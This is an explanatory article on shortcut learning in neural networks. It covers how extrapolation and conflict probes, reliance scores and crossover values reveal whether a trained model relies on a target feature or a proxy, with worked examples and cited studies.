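# Shortcut learning and proxy features in neural networks: finding out which feature a trained model relies on

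## What does it mean for a network to rely on a proxy?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to bring its outputs closer to the correct answers, called labels. Developers then score the network on a test set of examples from the same source that they kept out of training. A high score is the usual reason for trusting a network with new inputs. But a network can get a high score by using a property that merely accompanies the right answer in the examples, such as the grass around a cow. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The fault appears only on inputs where the property doesn't accompany the answer, such as a photo of a cow on a beach.

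### Two rules with the same error

Suppose a network is trained to output +1 for circles and −1 for squares. Half of its training pictures show a red circle and half show a blue square. A rule that uses only shape and a rule that uses only colour both label every training picture correctly, so both have zero training error.

A test set from the same source also contains only red circles and blue squares, so both rules classify every picture correctly. Ten times as many test pictures would not distinguish the rules, because two rules that give the same output on every input a source can produce have the same expected error on that source, under any measure of error. Mislabeled pictures do not help either, because both rules disagree with the same labels.

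| Picture | Occurs in training | Follow the shape | Follow the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | +1 | +1 |
| Blue square | yes | −1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | no | +1 | −1 |
| Red square | no | −1 | +1 |

A feature is any property computable from the input, from a single pixel to the shape of an object. The label is *y*. The target feature *t*, which many papers call the core feature, is the property of the input that defines the correct answer. Here it is the shape, with *t* = +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The proxy feature *p* is a property that agrees with the target in training but need not agree elsewhere. Here it is the colour, with *p* = +1 for red and −1 for blue. The training support is the set of inputs that the training process can produce. An input is out of distribution if the training process could not, or almost never did, produce it. Blue circles and red squares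 are both out of distribution.

A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. If all the circles in the training data are red and all the squares are blue, we can measure a model's reliance on colour by comparing its output on a red circle with its output on an otherwise identical blue circle, or by making the same comparison with squares. Both comparisons need an input outside the training support (a blue circle or a red square), so a test set from the training distribution cannot measure this reliance. Measuring it requires an extrapolation probe, which is a test input outside the training support on which the target and the proxy predict different outputs.

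A model can also rely on a proxy to different degrees. Suppose it computes *w*ₜ*t* + *w*ₚ*p*. On every training picture *t* equals *p*, so the output is (*w*ₜ + *w*ₚ)*t* and only the sum of the two weights matters. The weight pairs (*w*ₜ, *w*ₚ) = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore fit the training data equally well, as does (3, −2), which gives colour a negative weight.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new images of the same kind, but when the experimenters broke the link between location and category, its accuracy fell to chance because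 it had learned the locations.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the training distribution but fails on out-of-distribution tests. They place it in a series of nested sets. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass an ordinary test set, which excludes rules that have merely memorised the training examples. Shortcuts and the intended rule both pass. Which rule is intended depends on what people want. If someone were building a colour sorter with the same circles and squares and the same labels, shape would be the proxy.

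Many authors treat "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" as synonyms, but the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates them. It defines a spurious correlation as a link in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task. The link becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it, so a network trained on a dataset full of red circles may still follow shape. The survey also distinguishes correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time near water in nature, while a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of data collection. More careful sampling could remove the correlation with the signature, but the one with water would remain.

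### Perfect, partial and informative proxies

The coloured shapes involve a perfect proxy, which agrees with the target in every training example. Some definitions exclude perfect proxies because they require a spurious feature to predict the label imperfectly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects that requirement, arguing that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious. This seems right, since perfect proxies are the hardest to detect.

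A partial proxy agrees with the target on most examples but not all. Say one picture in twenty has the wrong colour for its shape. Following shape gives no errors, while following colour gives 5%. The training data therefore favour shape, but only weakly, because a network can follow colour in general and memorise the few exceptions. Such a network fits the training data perfectly and still scores about 95% on new pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that networks with far more weights than the task needs are especially prone to this. Scoring the exceptions separately would expose the problem, but only to someone who already suspects colour and has enough exceptions to measure accuracy on them.

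An informative proxy carries information about the label that the target feature lacks. This can happen when the label depends partly on facts missing from the input. Suppose shape now gives the right label 90% of the time and colour 80% of the time, with independent errors and equally common classes. A model using shape alone should be 90% confident in the label that shape indicates. With both features, it should be 97% confident in that label when colour agrees and 69% confident when colour conflicts. Flipping the colour therefore moves the ideal output by 28 percentage points, so some reliance on the proxy is statistically correct as long as the relationship between colour and label stays the same.

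*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) bases its definition on this case. It calls a feature spurious if, given the core feature, that feature still carries information about *y* during training but none in deployment. In the paper's experiment, a model used summary statistics of a numerical problem to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they sample, so stretching the scale of values changes some of the statistics but not the algorithms' behaviour. The model's R², the share of variation it accounted for, fell from 0.85 to 0.23 on stretched problems. A model limited to unaffected statistics scored 0.45 on both, so the scale-dependent information improved predictions on the original problems but made them worse on the stretched ones. The definition does not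 cover every proxy, however. If *t* already determines *y*, no proxy can add information, so the red circles would not count as spurious.

### Backgrounds and hospitals

The best-known partial proxy is the background of a photograph. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger a photo of a cow on a pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. Their main experiment used images from automatic wildlife cameras, whose backgrounds barely change. A classifier misidentified 19% of the animals at the locations it had trained on and 41% at new ones. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations, so the rise has several causes. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more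 than double the rate at familiar ones.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy on nine classes of object, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds carry usable information, but not that ordinarily trained networks rely on them. To measure reliance, the researchers tested ordinarily trained networks on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and on the same objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Because both sets contained pasted objects, the traces of cutting and pasting could not explain the difference. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower on the random backgrounds for networks trained on the nine-class data, and 6 to 14 points lower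 for networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, from which the photographs came. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find a background that changed the prediction to the background's class. Training on randomised backgrounds made a network much more robust to changes of background but less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful proxy for the class.

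The hospital where an X-ray was taken can be an informative proxy for disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% showed signs of pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They report AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two training hospitals, and 0.815 at a third hospital system in Indiana. The pooled score overstated how well the network detected pneumonia, because telling the hospitals apart raised it so much, so the lower score in Indiana doesn't clearly show that the network read lungs worse there.

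A second experiment varied only how well the proxy, the patient's hospital, predicted pneumonia. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia, but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 on external data from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the pooled set and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is what we would expect if the network relied on the hospital.

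Later accounts of the study by Zech and colleagues, including the one by Geirhos and colleagues, feature a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the scan. The evidence for the token comes from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, which it did almost perfectly. Most regions of the image were enough for that network to identify the hospital, so erasing the token would probably have left the proxy in place.

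### Equally accurate models that differ

When several rules fit the training data equally well, two networks with the same test score may have learned different rules. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with structural failure, where the most accurate model on that distribution must use the proxy. Their example is surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions. A doctor may mark a lesion because of something the image doesn't show, so the ink is an informative proxy. If a proxy always matches the target in the training distribution, a model that follows the target is as accurate as one that follows the proxy, so accuracy on that distribution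 doesn't favor either model.

Retraining should help distinguish the two failures. A defect that the data make unavoidable should reappear each time. If the data allow more than one solution, the defect may change with the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other chance elements of training, while the test score stays about the same. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy on ordinary images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

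The pixelation test shows that the copies differ, but not that a proxy is responsible. The same researchers' test of the language model BERT comes closer. They made 100 versions that rate how similar two sentences are, then compared each version's ratings of "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". Only the gender word changes, so the difference between the two ratings directly measures reliance on gender. All the versions agreed well with human ratings of similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions had learned the stereotype much more strongly than others, and it was almost impossible to tell which from their accuracy.

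The problem can also arise without a deep network. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model, with one parameter for the transmission rate and one for how long people stay infectious, to the early weeks of a simulated outbreak. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is a combination of the two parameters, just as the coloured shapes determine only the sum of two weights. Fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting guess for one parameter.

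### What breaks the tie

When several solutions fit the data, a training procedure tends to reach some of them rather than others. This tendency is called implicit bias. Geirhos and colleagues include it in a wider set of influences they call inductive bias, along with the architecture, the training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). For instance, a network whose architecture applies the same filters at every position could not easily have used the location of the stars and moons.

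If the implicit bias is strong, retraining with different seeds can also fail to reveal the ambiguity. Every copy may learn the colour rule even though shape fits the training data equally well. Agreement between seeds is therefore poor evidence that the networks rely on the target feature, although variation between seeds is good evidence that the data allowed more than one rule.

For simple models, we can work out the bias exactly. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If a model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features, its weights start at zero and the loss is squared error, gradient descent ends at the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the coloured shapes, where *w*ₜ + *w*ₚ must equal 1, that solution sets both weights to one half. The model then relies equally on shape and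 colour rather than on either alone, so on a blue circle their contributions cancel and the output is zero.

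## How does an extrapolation probe show which feature a model uses?

The linear model for the coloured shapes has only two weights, which show directly how much it relies on shape and on colour. A deep network may have millions of weights, and no single one represents shape or colour. Researchers therefore use the network's predictions on extrapolation probes to infer which feature it relies on.

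### The procedure

An experiment of this kind has five steps:

1. Name the candidate features and write down the rule that goes with each. For the coloured shapes, the rules are "circles are +1" and "red things are +1".
2. Train a network only on inputs where the rules agree (red circles and blue squares), and check that it has learned the task on new inputs of the same kind.
3. Build inputs where the rules disagree, such as blue circles. Everything else about the pictures, such as size and position, should vary just as it did in training.
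4. Compare the network's answers with the answers each rule gives.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

A conflict probe is an extrapolation probe that recombines familiar feature values so that the target and the proxy point to different answers. A blue circle is an example, because the network has seen blue and has seen circles, but never together. In an unseen-value probe, at least one feature takes a value that never occurred in training. For example, the probe could be a circle in a much deeper blue than any training picture.

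*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for *K* features with *L* possible values each. If the features are colour, shape and size, the first colour always appears in the training pictures with the first shape and the first size, the second colour with the second shape and the second size, and so on. The label is the number the features share. If the trained model is then shown a picture with the first size, the second shape and the third colour, an answer of 1 points to size, 2 to shape and 3 to colour.

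They then compute an accuracy for each feature *k* over all *Lᴷ* combinations of values:

accuracy for *k* = (1/*Lᴷ*) × Σ Pr[the network's answer = the value of feature *k*]

A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour. It scores exactly 1/*L* for shape, because shape and colour have the same number in one out of every *L* combinations. With three values, a feature the network ignores therefore scores 33%, and no network can score 100% for two features.

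Sometimes no feature scores close to 100%. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all agreed with the label. None of the three was enough to explain the networks' near-perfect accuracy on new photographs of the same kind, and the researchers suspected a shortcut that nobody had labelled. A network that weighs several features against each other could also produce intermediate scores. The procedure can only test the candidates named in step 1, and accuracies alone don't show whether a candidate is missing or the network uses a mixture of features.

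With more than two classes, a network can also give an answer that matches neither feature. Many studies of image classifiers discard those answers and report the fraction of the remaining ones that match the object's shape rather than its texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gives the shape answer on 8% of images and the texture answer on 2% gets the same fraction as one with 80% and 20%, even though the first network barely responds to either feature. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this problem.

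### Activation probes measure something else

The word "probe" has a second meaning in this field. An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations, the numbers its units compute for each input, to test what information they contain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019, which tested whether a layer's activations revealed, for example, a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length. They urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

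A good score from an activation probe doesn't show how a network performs its task, though the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that some researchers have treated it as evidence of this. In the coloured-shapes example, a network may answer purely by shape while colour remains easy to recover from its activations, because colour was in the pixels. And if the experimenter trains the activation probe only on red circles and blue squares, a probe meant to detect colour may detect shape instead. The experimenter again needs blue circles and red squares to tell the two apart.

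Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the inference. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then trained activation probes to tell past-tense from present-tense sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 82.9% accurate when the network's training data had contained both tenses. Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. In a further comparison, the same type of network started with random word vectors, and probe accuracy fell to 61.4%, still above chance.

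Comparing the scores of two activation probes doesn't show which feature the model relies on more. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), activation probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The paper interprets a high score as showing that the information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation.

An extrapolation probe doesn't show whether the network still represents the feature it didn't follow. If a network calls a blue circle −1, we know that colour outweighed shape in the answer, but the network may have lost the shape along the way or kept it and given it little weight. An activation probe could help to tell which. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses both approaches on images with an added texture. In some experiments, the researchers vary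 how often the texture matches the object while the network trains. In others, they freeze a trained network, fit a new classifier to its activations, and vary the match only for that classifier. They then test on images where object and texture conflict, and on images with one of the two weakened or removed. Results from the frozen networks show how easily a texture rule can be fitted to those activations, but not which rule the original training favoured.

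### Three training sets with the same gap

A conflict probe shows which of two equally good features a network prefers, but not what the network would do if the training data contained some evidence against the proxy. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a design from cognitive psychology to study both questions. They arranged the data in a 2 × 2 grid, always left out the same cell, and varied how they filled the other three.

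For the coloured shapes, the missing cell is the blue circle. Every training set is half circles and half squares, so two numbers determine the whole grid: π₀, the share of squares that are blue, and π₁, the share of circles that are blue.

| Training condition | Red circles | Blue squares | Red squares | π₀ | π₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 50% | 50% | none | 1 | 0 |
| Zero shot | 50% | none | 50% | 0 | 0 |
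| Partial exposure | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |

Cue conflict is the familiar case of a perfect proxy. The name is confusing because the two features agree throughout training and conflict only in the test.

In the zero-shot condition, every training picture is red, so colour cannot help to predict the label. Blue appears only in the test. This baseline shows whether the network can learn shape at all, and whether an unfamiliar colour is enough to disrupt its predictions.

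Partial exposure adds blue squares to the red ones. Shape still gives the right answer for every picture, but colour does not, since red circles and red squares have different labels. A learner that looks for the smallest set of features that explains the labels should settle on shape and classify the blue circle as a circle. Dasgupta and colleagues call this rule-based generalisation. An exemplar-based learner instead classifies a new item by its overall similarity to the training examples. It is equally likely to put the blue circle in either class, because the blue circle has the shape of the red circles and the colour of the blue squares. In the zero-shot condition the same learner would have classified it correctly, because no square shared its shape or colour. A network can fall anywhere on a continuum between these two kinds of learner.

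Writing *A* for the average accuracy on the missing combination after training in a given condition, the two measures are:

feature-level bias = *A*(cue conflict) − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = *A*(zero shot) − *A*(partial exposure)

Feature-level bias runs from −0.5, when the networks always follow the proxy, to +0.5, when they always follow the target. The propensity is 0 for a purely rule-based learner and rises as the blue squares reduce accuracy more. If accuracy is 95% in the zero-shot condition and 60% after partial exposure, the propensity is 0.35. Zero-shot accuracy is the baseline because a network may misclassify blue circles for reasons unrelated to blue squares, such as poor shape recognition.

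A feature-level bias of zero can mean that half of the networks follow shape and half follow colour, or that every network weighs both features equally and gives unreliable answers. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to look at the result for each seed.

### Testing the measures on points in a plane

Dasgupta and colleagues first applied the measures to models whose behaviour they could predict. Each example was a point in a plane, with the target on the horizontal axis and the proxy on the vertical. The four combinations formed round clouds with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 3 or −3 on each axis. The missing cloud was centred at (3, 3). Neither axis was easier to learn, and accuracy after cue-conflict training was at chance, as expected.

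A linear classifier showed no exemplar propensity, which is plausible given the geometry. After partial exposure, the squares are centred at (−3, −3) and (−3, 3), and the circles at (3, −3). The straight line that leaves the widest gap between the two classes is the vertical axis, and a classifier with that boundary does not use colour.

A Gaussian process showed a high propensity. It predicts a point's label from the labels of nearby training points, giving closer points more weight. The centre of the missing cloud is 6 units from both the red circles and the blue squares, so the two groups influence the prediction equally. Without the blue squares, the nearest points are the red circles at 6 units, followed by the red squares at about 8.5 units. A neural network with one hidden layer of two units had a propensity between those of the linear classifier and the Gaussian process.

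The researchers then adjusted the models to check that the measure changed as expected. They gave the linear classifier an extra input, the product of the two features, which let it treat particular combinations differently and raised its propensity. Penalising large squared weights reduced the propensity, and penalising the absolute size of the weights, which tends to push unneeded weights to exactly zero, removed it. Shortening the distance over which the Gaussian process treated points as similar raised the propensity, as did widening the neural network. A deeper network with the same number of units as the wide one had about the same propensity. Deeper networks can generally represent more complicated functions, so capacity alone doesn't explain the effect.

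### Film reviews and faces

For a test on text, Dasgupta and colleagues used reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The target was whether a review was positive or negative, and the proxy was whether it contained the word "film", which occurs in about half the reviews and no more often in positive than in negative ones. The researchers created each training condition by selecting reviews. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with 20 random seeds.

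| Training condition | Accuracy on the missing combination |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |

The feature-level bias was −0.3, so the networks mostly followed the word "film" when it agreed perfectly with the sentiment. In the zero-shot condition, they did well on reviews containing "film" despite never seeing the word in training. Partial exposure then added training reviews that contained "film", all with the opposite sentiment to those still held out. A rule based on sentiment also fits these added reviews, but accuracy fell by more than half, giving a propensity of 0.54.

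A learner that merely found the missing reviews equally similar to both classes would score about 50%. The networks scored only 30.1%, presumably because the word is also easier to learn than the sentiment. The propensity therefore partly measures feature-level bias, at least when one feature is much easier to learn than the other.

Experiments on photographs help to separate feature-level bias from exemplar propensity. Dasgupta and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels such as "male", "blond hair" and "mouth open". They chose six pairs of labels, made one label in each pair the target and the other the proxy, and trained residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, in a range of sizes. Feature-level bias differed widely between pairs. "Male" was easier to learn than "high cheekbones", while "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick" were about equally hard.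 Pairs with an easier proxy tended to show a higher exemplar propensity, but a line fitted through the results predicted a positive propensity even for a pair with no feature-level bias. Network size did not affect this result.

Removing training data can therefore improve accuracy. CelebA contains few blond men. When one small residual network was trained to recognise men, with blond hair as the proxy, its accuracy on blond men was 60.2% after partial exposure. Discarding the blond women, which left no blond people in the training data, raised it to 75.1%. When the network was instead trained to recognise blond hair, with sex as the proxy, discarding the men who were not blond raised accuracy on blond men from 49.8% to 68.2%.

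### Why one correlation coefficient is not enough

Researchers often describe a dataset by a single number, the correlation between proxy and target. For the 2 × 2 grid, with equal numbers of circles and squares, the strength of the correlation between being blue and being square is

ρ = (π₀ − π₁) / (2√(β(1 − β))), where β = (π₀ + π₁)/2 is the overall share of blue pictures.

This is one equation in two unknowns, so many datasets have the same ρ. Partial exposure, with π₀ = 0.5 and π₁ = 0, gives ρ = 0.58, and so does a dataset with π₀ = 0.825 and π₁ = 0.25. But in the second dataset a quarter of the circles are blue, so blue circles, which are missing under partial exposure, make up one example in eight.

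When Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on the equivalent CelebA data, the drop from zero-shot accuracy almost disappeared, although ρ was still 0.58. This is unsurprising, because the networks had now trained on the combination used in the test. The two-dimensional experiment is more informative because the change was much smaller. The researchers kept ρ at 0.58 and let the previously missing combination make up 0.5% or 5% of the data, and accuracy on it rose well above the level after partial exposure.

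The correlation coefficient ρ doesn't show which rules the training data exclude. After partial exposure, "circles are +1" fits every training picture, but so does "only red circles are +1". The two rules give blue circles different labels, and nothing in the training data favours either rule. A few blue circles labelled +1 would contradict the second rule, whatever the correlation in the rest of the data. A report that gives only ρ therefore doesn't show whether a probe lies outside the training support, which readers need to know first to interpret the probe.

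### Scoring a whole grid of values

The probes described so far each test one combination of two-valued features. If the features are continuous, an experimenter can vary both and map the network's predictions over the whole plane of feature values. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) derives a reliance score from such a map and uses it to show that networks can rely more on an easily extracted feature than on a more predictive one.

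They generated pairs of numbers, a target value *t* and a proxy value *p*, and embedded each pair in a list of 100 numbers that served as the network's input. The sign of each value agreed with the label most of the time but not always. After training, they tested the network on 900 probes, a grid of 30 values of *t* by 30 values of *p*. The grid extended to three times the average size of each feature in training, so its corners combine values that would almost never have occurred together in training.

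If *ŷ* is 1 when the network gives the positive answer and 0 when it gives the negative one, the score over *n* probes is

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(*p*)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*t*)| )

A network that follows only the proxy gives the positive answer on the 450 of the 900 probes with positive *p*, so the first sum is 450. Half of those probes have positive *t* and half negative, so the second sum is 0. The reliance is 2/900 × 450 = 1. A network that follows only the target scores −1, and one that gives both features equal influence over the grid scores 0.

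A high score is not necessarily a fault, because the proxy in this experiment can be an informative one. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculate the reliance of the optimal classifier on the same grid and subtract it:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The correction can be large. Suppose the sign of *t* matches the label 90% of the time and the sign of *p* 85% of the time, and the two values have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, as in the paper's main experiments. The target then already provides much of the proxy's information about the label, so the optimal classifier gives *t* about two and a half times the weight of *p* and has a reliance of about −0.67. A network with a reliance of −0.2 would have a shortcut bias of about 0.47, even though it seems to favour the target, because it uses the proxy far more than the optimal classifier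 does.

### From a winner to a weight

The result of a conflict probe depends on how strongly the test images present each feature, as well as on the network. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, showed this with a widely used set of images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They took one trained network and changed only the test images. On the original images, 21.4% of the answers that matched either feature matched the shape. This rose to 66.3% when the researchers removed the texture from the background, and to 89.1% when they also shrank the object to 25% of its size, which reduces the area of texture faster than the length of the outline. With the smaller objects, however, fewer of the network's answers matched either feature.

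*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) raises the related concern that a forced choice between shape and texture may not separate how conspicuous a feature is from how much the network depends on it. One way to avoid this problem is to include the size of the features in the measurement.

Suppose a model computes the score *s* = *t* + 3*p* and answers with the sign of *s*. In training, *t* and *p* are either both +1 or both −1, so the score is +4 or −4 and every answer is right. An experimenter can see the answers but not the formula.

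| Probe (*t*, *p*) | Score | Answer | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +4 | +1 | Nothing, since target and proxy agree |
| (1, −1) | −2 | −1 | The proxy outweighs a target of equal size |
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | The model also uses the target |
| (5, −1) | +2 | +1 | A target five times as large outweighs the proxy |

The conflict probe at (1, −1) suggests, on its own, that the model follows the proxy. The next two probes use values that never occurred in training. At (1, 0) the proxy is neutral, so a model that used only the proxy would have a score of zero. This model answers +1, so the target must have some weight. At (5, −1) the target outweighs the opposing proxy.

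The model's answer therefore changes somewhere between *t* = 1 and *t* = 5. The crossover value is the size the target feature must reach before the answer stops following an opposing proxy. With *p* fixed at −1, the score is *t* − 3, so the crossover value is 3. An experimenter can find it by testing values inside the interval. The model answers −1 at *t* = 2 and +1 at *t* = 4, which halves the interval, and further probes narrow it.

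For any linear score *w*ₜ*t* + *w*ₚ*p* with positive weights, the answer at *p* = −1 changes when *t* reaches *w*ₚ/*w*ₜ. This crossover value is the proxy's weight relative to the target's. The models *t* + 1.1*p* and *t* + 100*p* both answer −1 at (1, −1), so a conflict probe cannot tell them apart, but their crossover values are 1.1 and 100. Raising *t* slightly would correct the first model's answer, while the second model would follow the proxy in almost any situation.

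The reliance score also measures this difference. Over a grid with equal ranges for both features, *t* + 3*p* has a reliance of about 0.67, and any linear model that favours the proxy has a reliance of 1 minus the inverse of its crossover value. The grid detects the difference because it includes many pairs in which *t* is larger in magnitude than *p*, unlike a single probe at (1, −1).

Psychologists have long used a similar measurement for human perception, and *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) applies it to AI models. The experimenter mixes two cues in varying proportions to find the point of subjective equality, the mixture at which the model is equally likely to judge the stimulus as resembling either cue. For an unbiased model, this should be an even mixture. If the point falls above 50% of the second cue, the model is biased towards the first. The method also records how wide the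 band of uncertain answers is. This would be useful for a crossover value too, since networks trained with different seeds may switch at different points.

An experimenter who can see the model's scores as well as its answers, and knows that the model is linear, can find the weights using only feature values seen in training. The score of +4 at (1, 1) gives the sum of the two weights and the score of −2 at (1, −1) gives their difference, so the weights must be 1 and 3. But if the experimenter sees only answers, a conflict probe shows only which feature determines the answer at one pair of sizes. To measure the features' relative weight, the experimenter has to give at least one of them values that did not appear in training. In a nonlinear network, the relative weight may change with the size of the features. Repeating the search with a stronger proxy partially checks for this. At *p* = −2,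 a linear model's crossover value doubles from 3 to 6. If the network's does not double, no single ratio describes how it weighs the two features.

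## When does a probe mislead?

The search for a crossover value pushes a feature well outside the range the network trained on, so the result depends both on how the network weighs its features and on how it handles unfamiliar inputs in general. Conflict probes use familiar values, but the experimenter has to build an image or text that sets two features against each other and changes nothing else that matters. Even when a network follows the proxy, it may also have learned the target.

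### Straight lines far from the data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero when it is negative. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out what a two-layer ReLU network does as its input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction *v*. Once the distance *r* is large, a further step of length *h* changes the output by a constant multiple of *h*:

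*f*((*r* + *h*)*v*) − *f*(*rv*) → *βᵥh* as *r* → ∞

The slope *βᵥ* depends on the direction and on the training data. The proof assumes squared error and an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, but ordinary networks of various depths and widths also produced nearly linear outputs beyond the training range. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to those outputs, R² was above 0.99 every time. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, even when they had learned them well inside the range.

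A network that uses only the target can seem to mix target and proxy if it extrapolates in a straight line outside the training range. Suppose the correct output is *t*², with *t* between −1 and 1 in training, and the proxy *p* equals *t*² on every training example. The experimenter tests *t* = 3 with *p* = 1, where following the target gives 9 and following the proxy gives 1. A network that ignores the proxy but continues in a straight line from *t* = 1, where the slope is 2, outputs 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. This is halfway between 1 and 9, so the network appears to give the two rules equal weight.

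Testing a model on inputs far outside the usual range can also identify the wrong feature. For example, a small ReLU network can exactly compute the score *s* = *t* + 3*c*(*p*), where *c*(*p*) equals *p* between −1 and 1 and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. Inside the range, this is the same as the model *t* + 3*p* from the crossover example. At (*t*, *p*) = (1, −1), the score is −2, so the answer follows the proxy. At (10, −10), the two features are still equal in size, but the score is +7 and the answer follows the target. An experimenter who tested only the larger values would name the wrong feature for every input of ordinary size.

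Xu and colleagues also found that if the correct function is linear and the training support includes points in every direction from the origin, their two-layer network converges to that function everywhere, including outside the training range, as the data grow. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when one input dimension had been constant in training, or when some dimensions had taken only negative values. They note that spurious correlations break the condition because some combinations of features are missing, as when camels appear only in deserts. The coloured shapes are an extreme case, since every training picture lies on the line *t* = *p*.

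### Drift towards a constant answer

Images and text often produce a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to approach a single value. This value is close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction the network could make without using the input. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, that solution is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 80% of the training pictures are squares, the network tends towards giving any unfamiliar picture an 80% chance of being a square.

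The researchers trained networks on seven image datasets and one text dataset, with three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate small model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily that model could do so, the closer the networks' outputs were to the constant. Networks that predicted both a value and its uncertainty gave larger uncertainties on less familiar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

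Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that poorly match the patterns the weights respond to, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the output of the biases alone was close to the optimal constant solution. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to fool a network, are one exception to the drift, and the researchers cannot yet predict when others will arise.

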